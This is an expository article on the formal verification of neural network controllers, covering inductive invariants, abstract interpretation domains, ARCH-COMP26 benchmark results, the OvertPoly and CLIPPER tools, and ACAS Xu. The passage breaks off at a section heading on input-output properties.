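# Verifying safety properties of neural networks through invariant and reachability analysis

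## Reachable sets, invariants and fixpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using data. Many programs evaluate a network once and use the result, for example to label an image. Other networks run repeatedly. A vehicle controller reads the position and speed, outputs a steering command, and repeats this with new readings for as long as the vehicle runs. Some networks feed their internal state back into themselves. In such systems, one correct output is little evidence of safety, because a small deviation can grow over hundreds of steps into a collision.

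Testing runs the system from some starting points and looks for failures. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that covers every starting point and every disturbance in a model of the system. Most of its tools come from the analysis of ordinary programs, where loops raise the same difficulty. Floyd and Hoare founded the logic of program proofs in the late 1960s. A decade later, Cousot and Cousot's (1977) *Abstract interpretation* set out a general theory of computing with simplified descriptions of a program's states without losing any of its possible behaviours. Miné's (2017) *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* reports that the avionics, car and space industries now routinely use analysers based on this theory.

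There are two ways to prove that a system that acts repeatedly is safe. The first is to compute a set that contains every state the system can enter, and check that the set contains no unsafe states. The second is to find a set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe states, and check that every step from a state in the set ends in the set.

### Transition systems and safety

A transition system is a set of states, some of them initial, with a rule for which states can follow which. The notation x → x′ means that x′ can follow x. A state may have many successors, which lets the model account for wind, sensor noise and other factors the designer cannot control. In a neural network control system, the state describes the plant, the physical or simulated system that the controller acts on. The network maps the state x to a command u, and the plant's rule maps x and u to the next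 state. The command is not part of the state because x determines it.

A deliberately small case has a single number x as its state and a single neuron as its network:

u = ReLU(1 − x)

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5u + d, with d anywhere in [−0.1, 0.1]

ReLU, the most common activation function in the networks that verifiers handle, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The disturbance d may take a new value at every step. The state x starts in [0, 1] and is safe when −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.3.

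The reachable set consists of all states that the system can enter from its initial states, either within a stated time or at any time. A safety property requires that no reachable state is unsafe. To check safety over the next ten steps, an analyser can compute the set of reachable states for each step in turn. This is not enough when the system must stay safe indefinitely, because it could still enter an unsafe state at step eleven or later.

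Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so analysers use an over-approximation, a set that contains the true set and possibly more. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Soundness is relative to the model, and Miné warns that an analysis may well be wrong if the formal description does not match what the program does. The model can account for some of this mismatch, for example by representing floating-point rounding as a small interval of possible errors, just as d represents disturbances here.

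### Inductive invariants

An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. To prove one without following whole runs, a verifier needs something stronger, an inductive invariant: a set that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, write the full safety argument as three conditions, which for a set I read:

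1. every initial state lies in I;
2. if x lies in I and x → x′, then x′ lies in I;
3. no unsafe state lies in I.

These conditions involve at most one transition each, but together they imply safety for runs of any length. The proof is by induction. In any run x₀ → x₁ → x₂ → …, the state x₀ is initial, so it lies in I. If xₙ lies in I, then so does xₙ₊₁, because no transition leaves I. Every state of the run therefore lies in I, which contains no unsafe states.

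A true invariant can fail the one-step condition. *Abstract interpretation* (Monniaux, 2012) gives a program that sets i to 1 and doubles it while i is below 10,000. The values of i are powers of two up to 16,384, so "i lies between 1 and 16,384" holds in every reachable state. But that interval also contains 9,999, which doubles to 19,998, outside the interval. Although the program never produces 9,999, a check that looks only one step ahead from an interval cannot rule it out, so the smallest interval that passes is [1, 19,998]. A tighter invariant has to express that i is a power of two.

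The reachable set of a safe system is itself an inductive invariant that proves the system safe, so in principle the method can prove any safe system safe. But the reachable set may have no description compact enough to compute with, so practitioners look for a simpler invariant that contains every reachable state and no unsafe ones.

### The reachable set as a least fixpoint

Let X₀ be the set of initial states, R(X) the set of all successors of states in X, and

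φ(X) = X₀ ∪ R(X),

Let φ map a set of states X to the initial states plus the successors of states in X. A fixpoint of φ is a set X with φ(X) = X. The reachable set, A, is a fixpoint because successors of reachable states are reachable, and every reachable state is either initial or the successor of a reachable state.

A is also the smallest fixpoint of φ. If a set X satisfies φ(X) ⊆ X, then X contains the initial states and all successors of its own members, so it is an inductive invariant, and the induction above shows that A ⊆ X. Every fixpoint satisfies φ(X) ⊆ X, so every fixpoint contains A. Tarski proved more generally in 1955 that any order-preserving operator f on a complete lattice (an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound) has a least fixpoint. This fixpoint is the greatest lower bound of all elements x with f(x) ≤ x.

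A computer usually cannot calculate R(X) exactly, so it calculates a larger set, R♯(X), that contains R(X). A set X is a post-fixpoint if its computed one-step image lies inside it, R♯(X) ⊆ X. Because R(X) ⊆ R♯(X) ⊆ X, a post-fixpoint that also contains the initial states is an inductive invariant of the true system, even though R♯(X) may overestimate R(X).

Both routes to X end with the same containment check, because the argument does not depend on how X was found. Fixpoint iteration starts from the initial states and applies the one-step image repeatedly until the set stops growing or lies inside an earlier one. Direct invariant search proposes a candidate, checks it over one step, and revises it if the check fails. The candidate may be a designer's guess, a set from a control-theoretic proof, or the region where a trained function, called a barrier certificate, has a particular sign.

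### Kleene iteration with boxes

The standard form of fixpoint iteration carries the name of the logician Stephen Kleene. It computes

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ ⊔ R♯(Xₙ)

and stops as soon as Xₙ₊₁ lies inside Xₙ. The symbol ⊔ is the join, an operation that returns one shape containing both of its arguments. With exact sets and exact unions, Xₙ would hold precisely the states reachable in at most n steps. If the system has finitely many states, the iteration must stop, because each round before the last adds at least one of them. Real-valued states give no such assurance.

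An abstract domain is the family of shapes used to represent the sets. The simplest domain consists of boxes, which have one interval for each variable. Adding two intervals adds their corresponding endpoints, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and ReLU applies to each endpoint separately. Joining two boxes takes little computation but may add states that were in neither box. For example, the join of [0, 1] and [2, 3] is [0, 3].

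For the one-neuron controller the first round runs as follows. With x in [0, 1], the neuron's input 1 − x lies in [0, 1], so u lies in [0, 1] too. Half of x plus half of u lies in [0, 1], and the disturbance widens this to [−0.1, 1.1]. Further rounds give:

| Step | x before | u | x after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| 2 | [−0.1, 1.1] | [0, 1.1] | [−0.15, 1.2] |
| 3 | [−0.15, 1.2] | [0, 1.15] | [−0.175, 1.275] |
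| 4 | [−0.175, 1.275] | [0, 1.175] | [−0.1875, 1.325] |

Each image contains the set before it, so the joins change nothing here. At step four the upper end passes 1.3 and the analysis raises an alarm, which a better calculation will show to be false. More steps do not help, because the lower end halves its distance to −0.2 at every step and the upper end slowly approaches 1.4 from below. The boxes converge to [−0.2, 1.4] only in the limit, so the stopping test never succeeds.

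Guessing a box instead of iterating does not help either if the check uses box arithmetic. Suppose [a, b] contains [0, 1] and passes the check. Its lower end must satisfy a ≤ 0.5a − 0.1, so a ≤ −0.2. Its upper end must satisfy b ≥ 0.5b + 0.5(1 − a) + 0.1, which with a ≤ −0.2 gives b ≥ 1.4. Every box that passes is therefore too large to prove safety.

The box does not record how u depends on x. The bound of 1.1 in the first round combines x = 1 with u = 1, but the network outputs 1 only when x is 0. The true pairs (x, u) lie on the diagonal of a square, and the box covers the whole square. Error grows when each step's set is again enclosed in a simple shape. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and most of the engineering in reachability analysis goes into keeping it small.

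### Widening

To handle iterations that never end, Cousot and Cousot replaced the join with a widening operator. Its result must contain both arguments, and any sequence built with it must stabilise after finitely many steps. The crudest useful widening for intervals sets every bound that has moved since the last iteration to infinity.

Monniaux illustrates widening with a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 while it is below 1,000. Plain iteration takes about a thousand rounds. Widening jumps from [0, 3] to [0, ∞), which is stable. One more pass through the loop, called narrowing, then recovers most of the lost precision, because the loop's test cuts the interval to [0, 999] and the increment gives at most 1,000. The result, [0, 1000], is an inductive invariant.

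For the one-neuron controller, both ends of the box move in the first round, so widening returns the whole real line. Narrowing recovers nothing because there is no loop test to restrict the range. A milder variant of widening moves an unstable bound only as far as the next value on a prepared list of thresholds. With −0.5 and 2 on the list, the first round gives the box [−0.5, 2]. For x in this box, u lies in [0, 1.5] and the image is [−0.35, 1.85], which fits inside the box. Two rounds therefore prove that x always stays within [−0.5, 2], but this bound is too weak to prove a safety limit of 1.3.

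Widening can also make the analysis return a smaller invariant for a larger set of initial states. Monniaux describes a counter that may increase by one at each pass and returns to zero on reaching 100. If the counter starts at 0, the analysis ends with [0, ∞), and narrowing does not improve it. If the counter can start anywhere in [0, 99], the analysis immediately finds that [0, 99] is stable.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

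Keeping the relation between x and u removes the false alarm in one check. While x lies in [0, 1], the neuron's input 1 − x is never negative, so ReLU passes it on unchanged and u = 1 − x. Then

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) + d = 0.5 + d,

which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The image of [0, 1] is inside [0, 1], the initial states are inside by definition, and nothing in [0, 1] is unsafe. So [0, 1] is an inductive invariant that proves safety, and it happens to be the exact reachable set.

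A program can do this algebra automatically with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₚgₚ, with a centre c, fixed vectors g₁ to gₚ, and coefficients εⱼ that range independently over [−1, 1]. Variables that depend on each other can share coefficients, which preserves the linear relation between them. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, so u = 0.5 − 0.5ε₁, and the disturbance d is 0.1ε₂. The ε₁ terms cancel in the sum 0.5x + 0.5u + d, which leaves 0.5 + 0.1ε₂. Kleene iteration with zonotopes therefore stops after the first round on the problem where it never stops with boxes.

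Linear operations on zonotopes are exact, and so is ReLU if its input z has a fixed sign over the whole set. If z ranges over [l, h] with l < 0 < h, the graph of ReLU has a kink that a zonotope cannot represent exactly, so the analysis has to enclose the graph. Goubault and Putot, in *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, give a common enclosure, the strip between the parallel lines λz and λz − λl with slope λ = h/(h − l). A new coefficient ε represents the output's unknown position within the strip.

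Linear bounds, unlike zonotopes, don't require the two lines enclosing a ReLU to be parallel. For each neuron, the DeepPoly domain (Singh et al., 2019) stores one upper and one lower linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, along with numerical bounds. For an undecided ReLU, the upper line is the same as the zonotope's, and the lower line is either 0 or z, whichever encloses the smaller area. DeepPoly bounds a later quantity by substituting these linear functions backwards until only the network's inputs remain.

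The difference shows up in a harder check for the same controller, which is whether the whole safe interval [−0.5, 1.3] is inductive. Now z = 1 − x ranges over [−0.3, 1.5], so z can be negative or positive, and λ = 5/6.

| Shape | Computed image of [−0.5, 1.3] | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Box | [−0.35, 1.5] | no |
| Zonotope | [0.275, 0.75] | yes |
| Linear bounds | [0.4, 0.75] | yes |
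| Exact calculation | [0.4, 0.75] | yes |

The lower linear bound is u ≥ 1 − x. Substituting it gives x′ ≥ 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) − 0.1 = 0.4, which is exact. The zonotope's lower line must be parallel to its upper line, so its lower bound on x′ is weaker. Both methods prove that if the state starts anywhere in the safe interval, the controller keeps it there.

Precision has its price, and in fixpoint iteration much of the price falls on the containment test. For L rounds over p variables, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, put the cost of propagating a box at the order of L·p², and of testing containment at p. Zonotopes gain coefficients at every undecided ReLU, which pushes propagation to L²·p³. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope lies inside another is co-NP-complete, and even approximate tests become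 intractable above roughly 50 dimensions. Linear bounds cost about as much as zonotopes to propagate, but testing containment requires a projection that is itself co-NP-hard. (For networks whose output is itself the fixpoint of a converging iteration, Müller and colleagues can do without joins.)

### What a neural network verifier answers

A neural network verifier proves bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs in a given set. The user specifies the set and a condition on the outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition. A typical use is image classification, where the set contains all images within a small distance of a given one and the network must give them all the correct label.

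Goubault and Putot work through a toy classifier with two inputs near (1, 0) and two scores, the first of which must stay larger. If each input may vary by 0.1, boxes bound the scores by [1.6, 2.4] and [−0.4, 0.4], which proves the label correct. If each may vary by 0.3, the boxes widen to [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2] and overlap, so the proof fails. The label is still correct for all these inputs, because the scores are twice the first input and twice the second. A zonotope preserves these relationships between inputs and scores.

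Verifiers of this second kind, which propagate shapes through the network layer by layer, are sound and scale well, but they are incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove a true property. Complete verifiers translate the network into constraints for a general solver. This is either an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas over arithmetic, or a mixed-integer linear programming solver, in which case the constraints include a binary variable for each ReLU. Given enough time, complete verifiers can prove every true property that the constraint language can express.

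A plain feedforward network contains no loop, so verifying one evaluation needs no fixpoint. Repetition arises when the network is connected to the plant. For x in [0, 1], a verifier can prove that u lies in [0, 1], and no tighter bound on u is possible. This bound doesn't help prove safety, because the box calculation already used it. The proof also needs the fact that x + u = 1. If the plant is linear, its rule can be added to the network as one more layer, and the verifier can then bound x′ directly. For plants in general, Zhou and Tripakis point out that specialised verifiers cannot express the plant's behaviour, while solvers that can express it do not scale to networks of realistic size.

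### What no method can promise

Even the question about a single evaluation is hard. Each ReLU is either on or off, so N of them allow up to 2ᴺ combinations. Once the combination is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether some permitted input gives a forbidden output. The hard part is finding the right combination. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is quick to check, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem of propositional logic, into a network. The problem remains hard with one layer, simple specifications and minimal restrictions on the weights. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that it also remains hard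 when ReLU is the only activation function. In both titles, "reachability" refers to the outputs of one pass through a network, and repeated action adds to the difficulty.

For unbounded repetition, the obstacle is undecidability. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour for all programs. Miné notes that inferring invariants is undecidable even for a toy language of loops and arithmetic, if runs and values are unbounded. No algorithm can always find the best invariant of a given shape, either. Monniaux shows this with a program that runs some procedure P and then sets x to 0. The tightest interval for x at the end is [0, 0] if P terminates and the empty set if it does not, so computing it would solve the halting problem.

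Every practical method therefore needs human help, handles only a restricted class of systems, requires finite memory or a finite number of steps, or allows errors in one direction. A sound analysis of an endless control loop, for example, can raise false alarms.

For this reason, a failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe. Only a concrete run that reaches an unsafe state shows that. If an analyser computes the interval [0, 20] for an array index and the array ends at 10, the index may actually exceed 10, or the interval may just be too wide. A failed check of a candidate invariant is also inconclusive, because the state from which a step leaves the candidate may be unreachable, as 9,999 is in the doubling program.

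After an alarm, it often makes sense to look for such a run. The box iteration raises an alarm at step four because its box contains values of x above 1.3. Since d is at most 0.1, reaching such a value requires a previous state with 0.5x + 0.5u > 1.2. For x ≤ 1, the left side is always 0.5. For x > 1, the network outputs 0, so x would have to exceed 2.4, but the box at step three ends at 1.275. Therefore, no such run exists. An automatic tool that establishes this can discard the alarm and refine its abstraction, in this case by keeping the relation between x and u.

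## Neural controllers followed forward in time

The one-neuron controller acts on a plant that jumps from one state to the next. A car moves continuously, while its controller sends a new command only at fixed intervals. Forward reachability analysis deals with this by computing, one control period after another, sets that contain every state the car could be in at every moment up to a chosen time. (Backward reachability, which the FABRIC method also uses, starts from the unsafe states instead.)

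ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks.

### The cruise control benchmark

In one benchmark, a car with a neural network as its cruise controller (the ego car) follows a lead car that suddenly brakes. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, so the state consists of six numbers. With a dot for the rate of change and c for the commanded acceleration, each car obeys

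ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last equation makes the acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second, and its v² term is air drag.

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars, and the difference between their speeds. Its output is the ego car's command c. The network computes a new command every 0.1 s, and the car holds it until the next one arrives (known as sample-and-hold).

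The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the ego car starts between 10 and 11 m along at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Both cars start with zero acceleration, and the lead car receives a constant acceleration command of −2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the distance between the cars must be at least 10 + 1.4v metres, where v is the ego car's speed. At the start, the distance is at least 79 m and the required distance is at most 52.3 m, so the margin is at least 26.7 m.

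### One control period

Given a set that contains every possible state at the start of a period, a tool first bounds the network's output over that set. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for this. CROWN-Reach and immrax use CROWN, a linear bounding method much like DeepPoly. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the coefficients ε. For instance, the points (ε, ε²) with ε in [−1, 1] form a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent.

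The tool then encloses the plant's motion while the command stays constant. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do this with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains everything the polynomial leaves out. The lead car's position in the first period is a simple case. Its acceleration starts at zero, and ȧ stays between −4.2 and −3.3 for the whole 0.1 s. By Taylor's theorem, its position after t seconds is

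x + vt + r, with r between −0.7t³ and −0.55t³.

At t = 0.1 the interval for r is 0.15 mm wide, which is negligible compared with the 20 m of uncertainty in the starting position. The polynomial also shows how the new position depends on the old position and speed.

If t ranges over the whole period, the resulting set covers every moment in it, including those between two commands. A chain of such sets is called a flowpipe. The tool checks each piece of the flowpipe against the required distance, then uses the set at t = 0.1 as the start of the next period, repeating this for fifty periods to complete the proof.

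### Why the sets grow

Whether a tool can analyze all the periods depends largely on how it passes the set from one to the next. Another benchmark, TORA, shows this. A cart is attached to a wall by a spring, and the controller steadies it by turning a weighted arm. If we ignore the arm's small push, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ obey ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁. The point (x₁, x₂) then circles the origin at one radian per second, and a set of such points rotates without changing size.

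One of TORA's controllers acts once a second for 20 s, and the starting values of x₁ and x₂ form a square with sides of 0.1. After a second the square has turned by one radian, about 57°. The smallest upright box around it has sides cos 1 + sin 1 ≈ 1.38 times as long. If the tool keeps only this box, it has to turn the larger square in the next period and box it again. After 20 periods the box's sides have grown by a factor of 1.38²⁰ ≈ 640, to a length of 64, although the true set still has sides of 0.1. The safety property requires x₁ and x₂ to stay between −2 and 2, so the wrapping effect alone makes the proof fail.

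The simplest remedy is to split the initial set. Splitting the initial square into four squares with sides of 0.05 makes the final boxes half as wide. For pure rotation, the error shrinks only in proportion to the width of the pieces, but errors from enclosing smooth curves such as sines shrink roughly with the square of that width. More ReLUs also have inputs of fixed sign over a smaller piece. Halving each of n variables gives 2ⁿ pieces, but they are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel.

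Keeping symbolic links between steps directly reduces the wrapping effect. The tool stores the state after each period as a function of the initial state instead of enclosing it in a box. Twenty rotations by one radian then combine into a single rotation by 20 radians, and one box around the final result is only 1.32 times as wide as the original square, which gives a width of 0.13 instead of 64. With a nonlinear plant and a real network, every step also adds approximation errors and the stored expressions grow, so tools keep only as many links as is computationally practical.

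### What the tools proved in 2026

The other benchmarks include pendulums, a wheeled robot called the unicycle, a simplified airplane, a rotating rigid body (attitude control) and a docking spacecraft. Some require the system to reach a target, others to avoid unsafe states. "Undecided" below means the tool found neither a proof nor a violation, and a dash means the report gives no result. Times are in seconds.

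| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 65.6 | – |
| TORA, tanh controller | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.04 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.04 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
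| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | violated, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | undecided, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | proved, 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | violated, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | violated, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | undecided | – |
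| Spacecraft docking | undecided, 95.0 | – | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 32.6 |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller set, 227.2 | undecided, 6.5 | – | – |

The twelfth benchmark is an aircraft collision avoidance system that advises the pilot to climb or descend. CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three of its eight cases and found violations in the other five. JuliaReach ran four cases, proved two and found violations in the other two. Every case took less than half a second. The original property covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice. The tools instead fixed one rule for the whole encounter, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together, so their proofs do not cover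 the full property.

Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools. All the tools ran on the same server, but they use different programming languages, the choice of benchmarks favours some of them, and each team tuned its own settings. The immrax results also concern a different system, in which the network adjusts its command continuously instead of by sample-and-hold. The single pendulum violates its property under continuous control, and a simulation from a corner of the initial box is outside the safe range at 0.5 s. The other tools prove the property for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s. For attitude control, the results table lists a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text describes the benchmark as verified.

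Because of rounding errors, a simulated violation is not quite proof. CORA therefore simulates random runs and, if one violates the property, recomputes that run with reachable sets. JuliaReach encloses a run from a chosen initial point in the same way. For the airplane, starting at the highest initial value in every dimension leads to a violation within seven control periods.

The harder proofs relied heavily on splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could not verify the property for the full set, where positions and velocities range over [−0.4, 0.4], but did so for [−0.004, 0.004]. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach 72, but JuliaReach took twelve times as long. CORA's cart-pole proof covers 40% of the original range in each dimension.

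Two benchmarks, the cart-pole and the docking spacecraft, therefore remain open on their full initial sets. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so error can build up over 500 control periods. For the spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety condition, a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on distance. That is probably only part of the reason, because CORA's computed set grows very rapidly over time while simulated runs look stable. JuliaReach proves the property in about 7 s if the range of initial velocities is halved.

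How a network was trained can matter more than the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a procedure that updated the weights using whole sets of states rather than single points. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the ordinary controller as the set-trained one, and CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the other.

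None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The verdicts barely changed from 2025, and the main progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for its longest proof, for the double pendulum, from 40 minutes to 14.

### The loop as an optimisation problem

All four tools propagate sets through the system. OvertPoly, the tool presented in *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), instead turns each step into an optimisation problem that contains both the plant and the network.

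For example, to enclose the unicycle's forward motion, s·cos θ for speed s and heading θ, OvertPoly first breaks the expression into functions of one variable, s and cos θ, and encloses each between two chains of straight segments. For the cosine, the segments are secants and tangents. OvertPoly then places both enclosures on a common grid of values for s and θ, multiplies their bounds using interval arithmetic, and divides the grid into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions). Over each triangle, one flat surface lies below the true function and another lies above it. The space between these surfaces is the polyhedral enclosure, and a finer grid makes it tighter.

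Flat pieces suit mixed-integer linear programming. Some binary variables select the triangle that contains the current state, and others encode the undecided ReLUs, as in a complete verifier. A solver then finds the smallest and largest values each state variable can take after one step. These bounds form a box, which becomes the starting set for the next step.

This method, called concrete reachability, accounts for every link between plant and network within a step, but the box then discards the links between variables and between steps. In symbolic reachability, OvertPoly puts two or more steps into one program and bounds only the last state, so intermediate states remain variables shared by consecutive steps. A program for k steps contains k copies of the network and the plant, with all their binary variables, so it soon becomes slow to solve. OvertPoly makes the program smaller by dropping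 parts of the plant that do not affect the variable being bounded.

OvertPoly is considerably faster than OVERTVerify, an earlier tool of the same kind. In tests from 2026, it verified the cruise control benchmark in 12 s, compared with 111 s for OVERTVerify, and the unicycle benchmark in 3,941 s, compared with 16,348 s. But over an hour is still slow for a network with a single hidden layer, and the encoding does not support sigmoid or tanh controllers.

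### Branch and bound

Those tests come from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which presents CLIPPER, a faster successor to OvertPoly. CLIPPER keeps OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but replaces the integer program with the kind of linear bounds that fast neural network verifiers compute on graphics processors.

For each nonlinear term in the plant, CLIPPER loosens the polyhedral enclosure to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. The verifier can then treat the plant as more layers of the network. All the steps up to the time limit form a single loop-free chain of layers, and CLIPPER can propagate linear bounds through any part of it.

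Single linear bounds are often too loose to prove the property. CLIPPER then uses branch and bound, which repeats four operations:

1. Take an unproved piece of the problem and bound the relevant quantity on it.
2. If the bounds prove the property there, discard the piece.
3. If a concrete violation turns up, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise split the piece in two and put both halves back on the list.

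A split can halve the range of a state variable or fix the sign of a ReLU's input. CLIPPER can split later states as well as the initial one. For example, it can halve the range of the heading at step 15 and compute new bounds from each half onwards. To choose a split, it estimates from the gradient which one would improve the bound most.

By default, CLIPPER runs concrete reachability, which computes a box after every step. If a box fails the safety check, CLIPPER recomputes it with symbolic reachability, which carries linear bounds back to the initial state and the disturbances. The boxes from the concrete pass are still needed, because they give the range over which each linear bound must hold.

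These times, in seconds, are for benchmarks whose properties hold:

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12.0 | 60.4 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | unsupported | failed |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | failed | unsupported | failed |
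| Spacecraft docking | failed | unsupported | failed |

CLIPPER is much faster than OvertPoly, but its advantage over CORA depends on the plant. CORA does better on the unicycle and the navigation robot, whose reachable sets rotate as the vehicles turn. CLIPPER reports every reachable set as an axis-aligned box, and Akinwande and colleagues say the resulting wrapping error is the likely reason for CORA's lead.

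With a limit of 96 pieces, splitting intermediate states as well as initial ones made the final set 1.4 times smaller for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, and took 15 to 25% more computing time. CLIPPER could also split ReLUs, but it did not do so on any of these benchmarks. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were undecided in the initial pass. For networks this small, most of the error comes from the plant, so a better neural network verifier alone would help little.

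A weakness of the comparison is that Akinwande and colleagues replaced the competition's continuous plants with discrete versions. They used forward Euler integration, which moves the state in a straight line for a whole step at its initial rate of change. They modified CROWN-Reach to run on the discrete plants, and it failed on cruise control, which the unmodified tool proves in 2.9 s.

Euler integration can also change which properties are true. In TORA, each Euler step of 0.5 s multiplies the radius of the cart's circle by √1.25, so ten steps triple it, while the real cart's circle stays the same size. This probably explains why the properties of the tanh and sigmoid controllers fail in the discrete version, although three competition tools prove them for the continuous plant with sampled control. The single pendulum's property also fails in the discrete version.

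The CLIPPER paper lists an Euler step of 1 s for the TORA ReLU controller, one of the six cases it reports as proved. With that step, the cart's position goes from about 0.65 to roughly 0, −1.3 and −2.7, and the last value is outside the safe range whatever the controller does. Four other tools also certify this case, so the tests probably used a shorter step than the paper lists.

### After the last step

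For cruise control, the competition tools prove that the model keeps the required distance at every moment from 0 to 5 s, from every state in the initial box, if the lead car's command is exactly −2 m/s². The proof does not cover a lead car that brakes harder, an ego car that starts at 31 m/s, or a real car that does not follow the model's equations. A proof for an Euler version covers even less, because it applies only to the state at the end of each step.

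A controller that never brakes would pass this benchmark because the property covers only five seconds. From the worst starting position, an ego car that ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 m/s is still about 67 m behind it after 5 s, well above the required 52.3 m. It breaks the safety condition after about 6.6 s and hits the lead car after about 10 s, so a correct proof of the five-second property would not rule out the crash.

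Computing for longer extends the time a proof covers, but that time remains finite, and each added period takes more computation and reduces precision. A finite computation can prove safety for unlimited time if all states at the end of some period lie inside the initial set, because the same proof then applies repeatedly. This cannot happen in this benchmark because the lead car has slowed to about 23 m/s after 5 s, far below its initial range. Its command of −2 m/s² would have it driving backwards after about 16 s. A proof without a time limit needs a more realistic model of the lead car and an inductive invariant. For a similar cruise control, such an invariant comes from a control-theoretic proof.

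## Collision avoidance checked backwards from the collision

The cruise control proof starts from a small box of positions and speeds. A collision avoidance system for aircraft has to work for any direction and speed of the other aircraft, so a forward analysis would have to start from an enormous set. The set of collisions is far smaller, so an analyst can start there and work backwards in time, looking for an encounter that could have led to a collision.

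ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, has been studied often. Once a second it evaluates the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories to its own aircraft, the ownship. The advisories are weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5° per second), strong left and strong right (3° per second), and clear of conflict, which requires no turn. The vertical networks in the yearly competition imitate a related system that advises climbs and descents.

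### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of scores. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities, and computed how good each advisory is in each state. A state has seven parts:

- the distance ρ between the aircraft
- the direction θ of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
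- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is 0 if they fly at the same altitude
- the previous advisory

According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the table has 120 million grid points with five scores each and takes up over 2 GB. Older avionics computers have room for perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. The network needs only 2.4 MB, and in simulated encounters it did better than the table on most measures. They attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between grid points.

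A later version uses 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each has six layers of 50 neurons, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

### What input-output properties leave out

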